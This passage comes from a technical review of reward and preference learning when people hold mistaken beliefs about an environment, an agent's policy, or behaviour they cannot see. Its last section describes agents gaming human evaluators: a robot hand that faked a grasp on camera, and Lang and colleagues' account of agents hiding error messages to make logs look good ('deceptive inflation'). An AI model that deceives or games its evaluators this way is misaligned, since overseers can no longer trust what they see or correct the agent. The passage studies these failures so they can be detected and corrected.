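The second equation applies to every action the person thinks is possible. On the two-route floor, exp u_H is 0.88 for the long route and 0.06 each for a slip and a dry crossing on the short one. Adding the last two gives the 12% chance that the person takes the short route, and dividing 0.06 by 0.12 gives the believed slip chance of 0.5. If the walking costs are known, the learner can then use the soft Bellman equations to recover the penalty of 10, as a two-stage learner would. If the costs are unknown, the reward still has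 one free number per state, because u_H provides no information about r_H beyond that in π_H and T_H.

The learned function must first be normalised, because comparisons between equal-length clips determine it only up to a constant. If the clips show single steps from a shared start, that constant can differ between states. The learner can remove the ambiguity in both cases by subtracting log Σ exp u_H from the function in each state, summing over all actions and next states. This normalisation differs from the rescaling in EPS and cannot correct a wrong β. For example, if people answered with β = 2 and the learner assumed β = 1, it would estimate a believed slip chance of 0.2 as 0.06.

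The state–action surrogate in EPS does not allow this split, because it would have only one number for each route even if it learned the correct average over real outcomes. The person who believes 0.5 and has a penalty of 10 scores the short route 2.69 below the long one, and so does someone with an accurate belief of 0.1 and a penalty of 53.7. An agent with this surrogate could not tell these two people apart, although the first would be better off with the short route and the second with the long one.

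Gong's dissertation also contains a method called PrefBias, which keeps the two parts separate from the start. It fits this score to people's comparisons:

Σ_t [log T̂_H(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t) + r̂(s_t, a_t)]

Enough varied comparisons can determine how to divide the score between the two terms, because T̂_H must be a probability distribution. If people pick the clip they find more expected, r̂ should converge to log π_H, which already contains the effects of the false belief. The learned r̂ would equal r_H only if people added how plausible they find a clip to how much they like it. PrefBias uses Bayesian neural networks and can take the estimated true dynamics as its prior for the person's beliefs. In simulated navigation, landing and locomotion tasks with preferences based on false beliefs, its agents received more reward than those of PEBBLE, a preference-learning method that ignores beliefs,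 and about as much as agents given the true reward. The preferences were synthetic, so these results cannot show whether people judge clips this way.

### When the planning procedure is also unknown

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the person turns goals and beliefs into actions, usually through the Boltzmann rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner can be any such function, and it includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the policy p(R).

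Every reward then fits every policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme explanations of the same behaviour:

- The person has no preferences, and their planner ignores the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each state, and greedily maximises it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do, and greedily minimises their reward.

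Observing behaviour in more environments does not necessarily help, because an unrestricted planner can behave differently in each one. Whatever an agent does with these observations, at least one reward that fits the observed behaviour would give it a loss of at least half the maximum possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds almost nothing to that length. The extreme explanations are also close to the minimum length, since each needs little more than the policy itself. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, which the paper defines as one that can express the reversals and similar steps briefly.

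The paper also argues, without proof, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the extreme ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The learner therefore needs normative assumptions (assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake), which it cannot derive from behaviour.

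Gong and Zhang reply that the theorem does not apply to GeReL. They write feedback as Γ = C(R, M), where C is the computation that turns a reward R and a belief M into feedback. If C can be anything, a learner can pair any reward with the observed feedback, but a fixed C allows only the pairs of reward and belief that produce that feedback. They acknowledge that some ambiguity remains.

The reply is correct, but it rules out little on the two-route floor. With Boltzmann planning and known walking costs, the learner can reject any slip penalty below 5, because the believed chance of slipping cannot exceed 1. Every penalty of 5 or more still fits. If the walking costs are unknown, even the exact opposite of the person's reward fits. Suppose someone likes walking and falling, so the long route is worth 4, the short route is worth 1 and a slip adds 10. If this person correctly believes the chance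 of slipping is 0.1, they value the short route at 2 and choose the long one with log-odds of 2, as the mistaken person does.

Fixing the planner is also a normative assumption. It attributes all of the person's systematic mistakes to false beliefs and none to other biases, such as impatience.

### Learning how people plan

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could infer the planner from data. They used a value iteration network, a neural network structured like a planning algorithm. It predicts a policy from a map and a reward. Gradient descent can train the network when the reward is known, or infer the reward when the network is fixed.

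Shah and colleagues compared two sources of extra information. In one version, the learner first trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. In the other, it had 8,000 policies with unknown rewards and assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal. It trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Both versions assume the demonstrator plans the same way on every map. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks.

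The demonstrators were simulated on 14-by-14 grids, where moves sometimes went sideways. Some demonstrators were short-sighted or discounted the future inconsistently. Others had a false T_H. The overconfident ones overestimated the chance of each move's most likely result, and the underconfident ones underestimated it. The table shows the reward an agent obtained by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

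| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal | Learned, no known rewards or optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 2.6 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 2.6 |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 2.6 |
| Underconfident and noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 2.6 |
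| Average of all 12 demonstrators | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 2.6 |

The version with known rewards had the best average, mostly because knowing the rewards helped with noisy demonstrators who discounted inconsistently. The version that started near optimal did better for all four demonstrators with false beliefs. Shah and colleagues suggest that the version with known rewards did worse for lack of this start, which was a good approximation for most of the demonstrators.

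The last column comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without known rewards or a near-optimal start, the learner inferred almost worthless rewards but predicted behaviour best. On maps with the same rewards and new walls, it predicted 73% of the overconfident demonstrator's moves, compared with 62% and 64% for the other two learned versions, so a designer who chose among them by their predictions would have picked the one with the worst rewards. It scored 2.6 for every demonstrator, which suggests that training barely changed the rewards and that the network learned to predict moves without them.

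Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. With an exact planner, the reward inferred from an optimal demonstrator earned 98% of the maximum, compared with 86–89% for the learned planners. The exact planner also earned 97.5% with the overconfident demonstrator and 98.9% with the underconfident one, although it did not model their false beliefs. But it earned only 8.7% when the overconfident demonstrator was also noisy, and its average over all 12 was 71.9%, well below the learned planners' averages. An exact planner is therefore better only if its assumptions about noise are roughly right.

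These tasks probably understate the harm from false beliefs. An agent could do well by finding the most valuable square and staying there, and a demonstrator with a distorted view of the risks usually still went to that square. The two-route floor is harder because the reward has to include the right weight for a risk.

### Evidence from several environments

If the planner is fixed, a second environment can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes ambiguity that better experiments could remove from ambiguity that no behaviour could resolve, such as a constant added to every reward. If a learner can observe the person in any environment it chooses, the number of environments it needs grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

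Cao and colleagues show that two environments are often enough for a Boltzmann-rational person. In each one, the reward has to be a member of the family r_v. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives

log π₁(a | s) − log π₂(a | s) = [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)] − [v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)]

Each state and action gives one equation, and the unknowns are the two value functions, with |S| numbers each. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a designer can run before collecting any data. The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when their coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. A 10-by-10 grid passed the test when moves went to a random neighbouring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. It also passed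 when the dynamics stayed the same and only the discount factor changed.

These theorems assume that people plan with the dynamics in the equations, so the equations must use T_H when a person's beliefs are mistaken. Let k be the short route's reward advantage before counting slips, which is 3 on the original floor. The log-odds of choosing the long route are then pP − k. Suppose the person chooses on two floors with true slip chances of 0.1 and 0.3, but believes the chance is 0.5 on both, so their log-odds are 2 each time. A learner that uses the true chances has to solve 0.1P − k = 2 and 0.3P − k = 2, which gives P = 0 and k = −2. These values imply that slipping does not matter and that the short route is less pleasant to walk than the long one. Adding the second floor therefore changes the learner's estimate of the slipping penalty from too high to zero.

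A learner given the person's belief of 0.5 on both floors would avoid this error, but it would get the same equation from each and could not find P. It can find P only if the person's belief varies. Suppose a designer convinces the person that the slip chance on the original floor is 0.3, and their log-odds fall from 2 to 0. The learner can then solve 0.5P − k = 2 and 0.3P − k = 0 to get P = 10 and k = 3, without being given either value. The texts in the elf trial changed beliefs in this way without changing the task. To use this method, a designer would need a more precise measure of belief than a five-point rating.

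The estimate of T_H will contain errors, which can make the rank test misleading. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix passes the test if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each action's transition matrix. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this threshold is about 2.5ε. Passing means that the exact policies would single out one reward, but the estimated reward may still be inaccurate. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the policies can have large effects when the equations are nearly redundant.

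A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. People behave differently as the end of a task approaches, even if their goals and surroundings stay the same. Cao and colleagues show that these changes in behaviour can determine a reward that stays constant over time, provided the reward at the end is known and different sequences of actions spend sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. Here too, if a person is mistaken about the environment, their behaviour depends on the time they expect to spend in each state.

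If nothing the agent does affects a variable such as the weather, a bonus for sunny days never changes its choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward cannot then be identified from any number of environments, but this need not matter for behaviour. In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations under four wind patterns left the reward ambiguous, yet every reward that fit them gave the best policy under new wind patterns. Restricting the reward can remove the ambiguity. In a model of a company's investments with 400 states, two environments gave a matrix of rank 552, but identifying the full reward required rank 799. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, they recovered the weights exactly.

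More recently, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises this ambiguity for the most common models of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the approach to people whose impatience changes with the delay, and treats the transition function as part of the model of behaviour. For a person who is mistaken about the dynamics, that function is T_H, so which rewards a learner cannot tell apart depends on the person's beliefs.

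This matters most when the person wrongly thinks something is beyond the agent's control. Suppose an owner believes that carpets wear out only with age, but the robot's wheels also damage them. The owner's choices between routes will not depend on how much they care about the carpet, so those choices cannot reveal how much they care in any set of environments where they keep this belief. An agent that plans with the true dynamics needs this information because its choice of route affects how much damage it causes.

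## Beliefs about what the agent can do and intends

A person can understand the environment perfectly and still misjudge an action because they are wrong about what the agent will do next. On the two-route floor, someone who expects the robot to slip half the time may think the ice is worse than it is, which is a belief about the dynamics, or that the robot places its feet carelessly, which is a belief about the agent's policy. Both beliefs lower the value of the short route to −6, so they lead to the same choices. But training can change how the robot walks, though not the ice, so a belief about the policy can be right when the person gives feedback and wrong once the agent has learned from it.

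### Judging an action by what the agent will do next

The regret model assumes that people judge an action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues argue that such feedback can produce very bad agents. In their example, a road beside a cliff is a good choice for a car that will steer well all the way along it but a terrible one for a car that will drift.

Their belief-based preference model scores each clip by

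Σ_t γ^t [Q_H(s_t, a_t) − V_H(s_t)]

and predicts choices with the usual logistic formula. Q_H and V_H are the values of actions and states if the agent follows π_H, the policy the person expects. GeReL derived π_H from the person's goals and their beliefs about the dynamics, as though they expected the agent to act fairly sensibly. Here π_H can be any policy, including one full of blunders.

A small decision problem from the same paper shows the effect. The agent first chooses between a safe action, which earns 0, and a risky one, which leads to a fork. At the fork, one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. Without discounting, a person who thinks the agent will pick the winning action with probability q values the risky option at 20q − 10. Two people can agree about the rewards and where every action leads but differ on q. A person with q = 0.6 prefers the risky option with log-odds of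 2, or 88% of the time, while a person with q = 0.4 prefers it only 12% of the time.

### The most useful belief

Marklund and Van Roy's value term can compensate for a mistaken π_H, but their method does not specify what people ought to believe. Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief by the policy it leads to. They take a fixed, finite set of clip pairs and consider every way a person could answer. Each set of answers would train a policy, and J* is the average return of the best one. A belief is ideal if it leads a person to give the answers that train that policy.

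This definition does not require the belief to be accurate. If comparisons are unlimited and noiseless, and the agent can represent any policy, people should answer as though the agent will act optimally. Suppose the untrained agent always loses at the fork but will also learn from the comparisons which action wins there. A person who correctly predicts the untrained agent's behaviour would steer it away from the risky option, and the trained agent would miss a reward it could easily have collected.

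People may well judge an agent by its current behaviour. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), observers watched robots learn two tasks. They rated one robot as the faster learner early on and the other as faster later, which matched the robots' learning curves. Observers who notice progress could extrapolate from it, but the ideal belief may also depend on the true dynamics and the learning algorithm, and few people giving feedback would know either.

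### A bound on the cost of a wrong belief

Let δ be the difference between the person's value for one action in one state and the ideal belief's value for it. Dandekar and colleagues' theorem limits the damage from this error:

J ≥ J* − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the average return of the agent trained on the person's answers. The theorem assumes that each clip shows a single step, that the answers contain no noise, and that training produces a deterministic policy consistent with all the answers.

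According to the proof, this policy takes whichever action the person values most in each state, so an error about one action a′ in state s′ can change the policy only there. A standard identity then gives the change in return:

J − J* = d(s′) / (1 − γ) × [Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, a*)]

Here d(s′) is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in s′, and a* is the action the best trained policy takes there. Q is an action's true value if the agent follows the best trained policy afterwards. The proof then replaces the bracketed term with −δ. Since d(s′) is at most 1, the bound follows.

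The replacement works only if the ideal belief's values equal the best trained policy's true values, which the definition does not require. A belief can rank actions correctly while getting their values badly wrong. At the fork, suppose γ is 0.9 and the person thinks the agent would win 49% of the time. They then value the risky option at −0.18 and prefer the safe one. Someone who thought the chance was just above 50% would give the answers that train the best agent, so their belief is ideal. The paper measures δ from the nearest ideal belief, so δ is about 0.18 here and the permitted loss is about 1.8. The real loss is 9, because the best trained agent takes the risk and wins.

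Measuring δ from the best trained policy's true values repairs the theorem. δ becomes 9.18 in this example and the bound on the loss becomes 91.8, which is correct but uninformative. In the proof, the person's values determine the action in every state, so the best trained policy is an optimal one. The repair therefore narrows the theorem to the loss from doubting an agent that could learn to act perfectly, and excludes agents with lasting limitations.

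A corollary covers several errors by replacing δ with the largest of them. Its proof assumes that the errors occur in different states, and two errors in the same state can cause a larger loss. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 0, with γ again at 0.9. The actions' true values are 10 and 9. A person who estimates them at 9.4 and 9.6 is wrong by 0.6 on both and prefers the worse action. The trained agent then earns 0 instead of 10, although the corollary bounds the loss at 6. In general, the loss from two errors of δ in the same state can be as large as 2δ / (1 − γ).

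However, a false belief about the policy alone could not produce these numbers, because the person values the worse action at 9.6 and no policy can make it worth more than 9. They must also be wrong about the dynamics or the reward. If people know both and misjudge only the policy, they can undervalue actions relative to optimal play but never overvalue them, and the corollary's bound holds even for two errors in one state. The doubled loss arises when people have a belief mismatch as well as a mistaken view of the agent.

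### Agents that cannot act perfectly

Dandekar and colleagues simulated agents with lasting limitations in a 7-by-7 grid. The reward is 200 for reaching the goal, −200 for entering either of two cliff cells and −1 for every other step. With probability ε, the agent takes a random action instead of following its policy. The simulated person assumes that this probability is ε′ and that the agent otherwise does as well as it can. The researchers generated preferences between random trajectories for each ε′ and used them to train agents with each ε. The table shows the average returns.

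| Error rate the person assumes (ε′) | Agent with ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The best result in each column is in bold. Accurate beliefs gave the best results for three of the four agents. The exception is the agent that errs 10% of the time, which earned 3.11 from a person who thought it never erred and 1.47 from a person who knew its error rate. The 95% intervals extend at most 0.17 either side, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

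The results also did not get steadily worse as the assumed error rate moved away from the true one. For the perfect agent, assuming an error rate of 0.5 worked about as well as assuming 0.1, and better than assuming 0.3. For the clumsiest agent, the worst assumption was 0.1, not 0.

Dandekar and colleagues explain that overconfident feedback teaches a clumsy agent to walk close to the cliffs, from which it often falls. This is plausible, but overconfidence did little harm in their results. Assuming a perfect agent did at most 1.09 worse than the best assumption for the same agent, while each of the other three assumptions did at least 4.4 worse for some agent. A designer who did not know the agent's error rate would have done best here by asking people to assume the agent was perfect.

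The sizes of these differences are hard to interpret. An agent that walked straight to the goal would collect about 190 before discounting, so either the researchers rescaled the returns or even their best agents often failed. The grid also has only one kind of limitation, random failure, and an agent that fails in particular situations might need quite different feedback.

### Watching a car crash before judging it

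Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error.

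People who had seen the safe drive were more willing to choose the faster clips than those who had seen the crash (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31. If there were no ties, a random person from the first group would prefer fast driving more strongly than a random person from the second about 66% of the time.

The analysis included only 138 of the 259 people, and only the answers they were highly confident about. This weakens the evidence, because the videos may have affected confidence as well as preferences. If the crash made some people unsure of their answers, removing those answers would make the groups no longer comparable, even though people were assigned to them at random.

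It is also unclear which belief the videos changed. Someone who sees a car crash may conclude that the car makes bad decisions, that its brakes are poor or that the road is slippery. Only the first is a belief about the policy. Still, the study suggests that a short video can shift preferences, so a designer could try to correct people's beliefs before collecting feedback, provided this informs people rather than manipulates them.

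### Inferring what the agent is trying to do

People who work alongside an agent also need to know which goal it is pursuing. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person and an agent share the task of visiting two places, and the person would normally go to whichever is nearer to the person. An agent that models only this habit goes to the farther place, even if that is a long trip for it. But if the person watches where the agent is heading and chooses the other place, the agent can head for the nearer place and leave the farther one to the person, which may be faster overall.

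Yu and colleagues base their model on level-k reasoning, an idea from economics in which a level-0 player ignores everyone else and a level-1 player assumes the others are at level 0. They trained a neural network on people's recorded moves to predict π(a | s, g), the probability that a person with goal g takes action a in state s. This is their behavioural level-0 model. A behavioural level-1 person expects the agent to move the way people do and infers its goal with Bayes' rule:

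B(g | moves so far) ∝ λ(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × π(a_t | s_t, g)

Here λ(g) is the probability the person assigned to goal g before the agent moved. The full formula also contains the probability of each next state, which cancels because it is the same for every goal. A standard level-1 person uses the same rule but expects the agent to take the shortest path.

Yu and colleagues had 190 people play a game on an 8-by-8 grid with a simulated partner. The pair earned points if both reached a star or both reached a triangle without colliding. Although the researchers told participants which goal to aim for, the pairs reached matching goals only 55% of the time. The network predicted 79% of the moves of people it had not been trained on, compared with 45% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path.

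The model of people's beliefs performed less well. In a simpler game, 200 people watched recorded moves and guessed which of two goals the player was heading for. They were right 59% of the time. The behavioural model agreed with their guesses 58% of the time and the standard model 50%. Yu and colleagues also report each model's cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. The behavioural model scored 0.75 and the standard model 0.93. Giving each goal a 50% chance every time would have scored 0.69, so the behavioural model's predictions were still overconfident.

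### Agents that expect to be watched

The belief model can still help an agent coordinate with people. Yu and colleagues trained three agents for the star-and-triangle game. The first practised with a copy of itself, the second with a simulated person who ignores the agent (level 0), and the third with a simulated person who infers the agent's goal (level 1). The table shows how well each agent did with each simulated partner.

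| Simulated partner | Agent trained with itself | Agent trained with level 0 | Agent trained with level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first agent | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Ignores the agent | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The agent trained with level 1 does 0.06 worse than the agent trained with level 0 if its partner ignores it, and 0.11 better if its partner infers its goal. It is therefore the better choice when more than about a third of partners infer its goal.

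Real people seem to pay enough attention. Yu and colleagues recruited 200 people, divided them among the three agents and did not tell them which goal to choose. The agent trained with level 1 did better than the agent trained with level 0 (p = 0.0014), which did better than the agent trained with itself (p < 0.0001). The order was the same in another experiment with 300 people, in which the players moved on separate grids and could not collide.

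One layout shows where the advantage can come from. The agent trained with level 1 moved upwards first, which made it clear it was heading for the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went to the star too. The agent trained with itself moved downwards, towards neither goal in particular, and only 5 of its 13 partners ended up at the matching goal. In a different layout, most agents waited for the person to commit first, and the training made little difference. Yu and colleagues chose these layouts as illustrations, so the layouts do not show how often either pattern occurs.

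These are small grid games, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their models assume people's behaviour and beliefs stay the same. A person who played hundreds of games with one agent would presumably learn its habits and stop expecting it to move like a human.

### A bonus for the expected move

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues rewarded the agent directly for making its goal easier to infer. Its total reward can be written as

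r_A(s, a) + η log π(a | s, g)

where g is the agent's actual goal and η sets the size of the bonus. They describe this bonus as encouraging behaviour from which people can infer the goal. But π(a | s, g) is the probability of the action given the goal, whereas an observer needs the probability of the goal given the action. An agent can increase the first without increasing the second.

Suppose the agent's goal is ahead and to the right, and another possible goal is ahead and to the left. People heading for either one usually start by going straight. The table compares Yu and colleagues' bonus with two alternatives. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) describes a framework that rewards an agent according to the probability an observer would assign to its goal after seeing the action. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares how likely the action is under the agent's goal with how likely it is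 under the alternative goal most easily confused with it. The last column shows the logarithm of the ratio of these two likelihoods.

| Move | Probability if heading right | Probability if heading left | Log-probability bonus | Observer's probability for the right-hand goal | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.20 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
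| Left | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.30 | 0.25 | −1.10 |

The log-probability bonus favours going straight on, which gives the observer no information, while both alternatives favour going right. Yu and colleagues' formula therefore rewards explicability and has the same form as the log π_H term in Gong and Zhang's surrogate reward. The alternatives reward legibility, which is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the agent's goal.

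The log-probability bonus can still make goals clearer in practice, because an agent trained without human data may move in ways that don't fit any goal a person would think of. Yu and colleagues tested the bonus with 200 people, who watched four to eight moves and guessed the goal. People guessed more accurately when the bonus came from the behavioural model than from the shortest-path model. This supports learning π from people but does not show whether a legibility bonus would have worked better.

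### Moving as expected or moving clearly

Roboticists had drawn this distinction a decade earlier. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) point out that an observer who knows the goal predicts the motion, and one who sees the motion infers the goal. They call motion "predictable" when it matches the observer's prediction and "legible" when it reveals the goal. Predictability corresponds to explicability here.

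They assume that people expect a robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. Let V_G(x) be the lowest cost of reaching goal G from point x. If the robot started at S and is now at Q, the observer's belief is

P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

The observer favours the goal the robot has made the most progress towards. A motion's legibility score is the average probability the observer gives to the true goal during the motion, with more weight on earlier moments.

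Suppose a robot's hand is reaching for one of two cups, both 4 units ahead, one 3 units to the left and the other 3 units to the right. The cost function is path length, and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely. The most explicable way to reach the right-hand cup is a straight line of length 5. After one unit of movement, the observer gives that cup a probability of 69%. If the hand instead moves one unit directly to the right and then heads for the cup, the probability after the first unit is 77%, but the path is about 9% longer. The sideways movement makes the goal clearer early on, but an observer who already knew the goal would not have expected it.

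A robot can sacrifice too much efficiency for legibility. With Dragan and Srinivasa's cost, which is based on squared speed, the legibility score in a two-goal scene keeps rising as the detour grows, so an optimiser with no limit produces increasingly strange motion. Real observers eventually start to suspect that the robot is malfunctioning or doing something other than heading for either goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a maximum cost for the motion, and their user study confirmed that clarity declines beyond a certain point.

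They also tested the distinction with 432 people, who watched a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. Legible motion helped people identify the goal sooner and more accurately (p = 0.019), though the effect was small. People rated the direct motion 0.8 points closer to what they had expected on a seven-point scale, but this difference did not appear for HERB.

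When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. One thought its hand was too big to avoid knocking over the other object, and another thought the arm was not flexible enough to reach straight for the target. A designer who wants explicable motion may therefore need to know what each observer thinks the robot's body can do. Legibility depends on the same expectations, because observers infer the robot's goal using the cost they think it is minimising.

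Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015). The robot fetched a coloured cup and the person gathered the ingredients for that colour, so they could start early if they recognised which cup the robot was reaching for. People coordinated better with legible motion than with predictable motion, and better with predictable motion than with a standard planner that only avoided collisions. The gap between predictable motion and the standard planner is probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose the standard planner's least legible paths.

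Participants also rated the legible motion as best matching their expectations, although a practice round had accustomed them to predictable motion. Dragan and colleagues think people rationalised whichever motion was easiest to work with. In a follow-up where nobody had to infer the robot's goal, people rated the predictable motion as more expected. Ratings collected after a shared task may therefore partly measure how useful the motion was, which is a problem for a designer who wants to learn π_H from them.

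The choice between the two kinds of motion depends on what the person already knows. Someone who has just told the robot which cup to fetch gains nothing from an exaggerated reach. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that conveying a goal through movement matters when the robot has no explicit way to communicate it. If the robot can announce the cup's colour, it can reach for the cup as the person expects.

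## Beliefs about behaviour the person cannot fully see

People can also be wrong about what the agent has already done. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from people's feedback. Instead, it learned to hold itself in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

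The evaluators' approval was reasonable given what they thought they had seen, but the learner wrongly treated it as approval of what had actually happened.

### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this mistake. An evaluator sees observations o, such as a video from one angle, and forms a belief B(ξ | o), the probability that trajectory ξ lies behind them. They score the observations by the average return they expect under this belief:

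Σ_ξ B(ξ | o) G(ξ)

G(ξ) is the trajectory's real return under the person's own reward. Choices between observations follow the usual logistic formula. B can be any probability distribution, but a careful evaluator would derive it from T_H, what the camera can show, and what they expect the agent to do. A mistake about any of these can distort the score.

An ordinary reward learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, then with unlimited comparisons the learner will score each trajectory by how good it looks to the evaluator, and the agent will maximise that score.

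Suppose the short route on the two-route floor has two lanes. A camera covers the open lane, where the robot slips 10% of the time. A wall hides the other lane, where the robot slips 20% of the time but the person thinks it slips only 5% of the time.

| Route | Real average return | Average return as it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Open lane | −2 | −2 |
| Hidden lane | −3 | −1.5 |
| Long route | −4 | −4 |

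The robot learns to use the hidden lane, where a slip never lowers its score.

Lang and colleagues measure two errors. The overestimation error is the average amount by which trajectories look better than they are, counting only those that do. The underestimation error is the same for trajectories that look worse than they are. In the hidden lane the errors are 1.9 and 0.4, and both are zero in the open lane. An agent shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than a truly optimal agent and has a larger overestimation error. The definition does not require an intention to mislead.

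The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent reduces the person's underestimation error by accepting a lower true return. Suppose the robot slips only 5% of the time in the hidden lane, but the person suspects 50%. The hidden lane is worth −1.5 but looks like −6 to the person, so the robot uses the open lane and earns −2. The person then estimates the robot's return more accurately, but that return is 0.5 lower than it would have been in the hidden lane.

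Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the best-looking agent is suboptimal and the optimal agent looks worse. The apparent return equals the real return plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Switching from the optimal agent to the best-looking one raises the apparent return and lowers the real one, so the overestimation error must rise or the underestimation error must fall.

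A limited view alone does not cause this bias. If the evaluator knew the true dynamics and the agent's exact policy, and reasoned perfectly, the apparent and real average returns would be equal even if the evaluator saw nothing. In the first example, a person who knew that the robot slips 20% of the time behind the wall would score the hidden lane at −3, and the robot would use the open one. Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic, and the agent's policy also changes as it trains.

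### Correcting for a known belief

Lang and colleagues found in two small simulated tasks that a learner that knows B can do better. In both, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. In the first task, the agent can suppress the error messages from a failed installation, so the log looks as if the agent never tried. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long, detailed log that the evaluator dislikes.

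Ordinary learning chose the wrong action in all four reported settings. Depending on how the simulated evaluator interpreted an empty log, the agent hid errors, attempted an installation it should have skipped, skipped one it should have attempted, or filled the log with detail. A learner that knew the evaluator's exact beliefs chose the best action in three settings but still hid errors in the other.

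It failed there because the feedback did not contain enough information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two rewards. The hidden lane has the same problem: if the person thinks the robot slips there 5% of the time, feedback reveals only the sum of 0.95 times the return of a dry crossing and 0.05 times the return of a slip. Adding 19 to the reward for a hidden slip and subtracting 1 from the reward for a hidden dry crossing leaves this average unchanged. At the true slip chance of 20%, the same change raises the lane's real value by 0.2 × 19 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.

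Lang and colleagues describe this ambiguity exactly. If B is a matrix that converts returns into scores, its kernel, ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave every score the same. The matrix Γ converts a reward for each state into returns, and its image, im Γ, is the set of returns that some reward can produce. Unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and any element of

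ker B ∩ im Γ

In the second task, this set contains only zero, so the feedback is sufficient. In the first task, it also contains nonzero elements, and Lang and colleagues attribute the learner's one success there to luck. This ambiguity can change which policy is best, unlike potential shaping under the usual conditions.

### Describing beliefs by features

The ambiguity in the hidden lane arises because the learner treats hidden and visible slips as unrelated, although the person probably dislikes both equally. It is also unrealistic to expect anyone to hold a probability for every possible trajectory. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address both problems by assuming that people think in terms of features, such as the number of slips. Their human belief model has four parts:

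- the set of features the person cares about;
- the ontology, λ(ξ), which lists how much of each feature a trajectory really contains;
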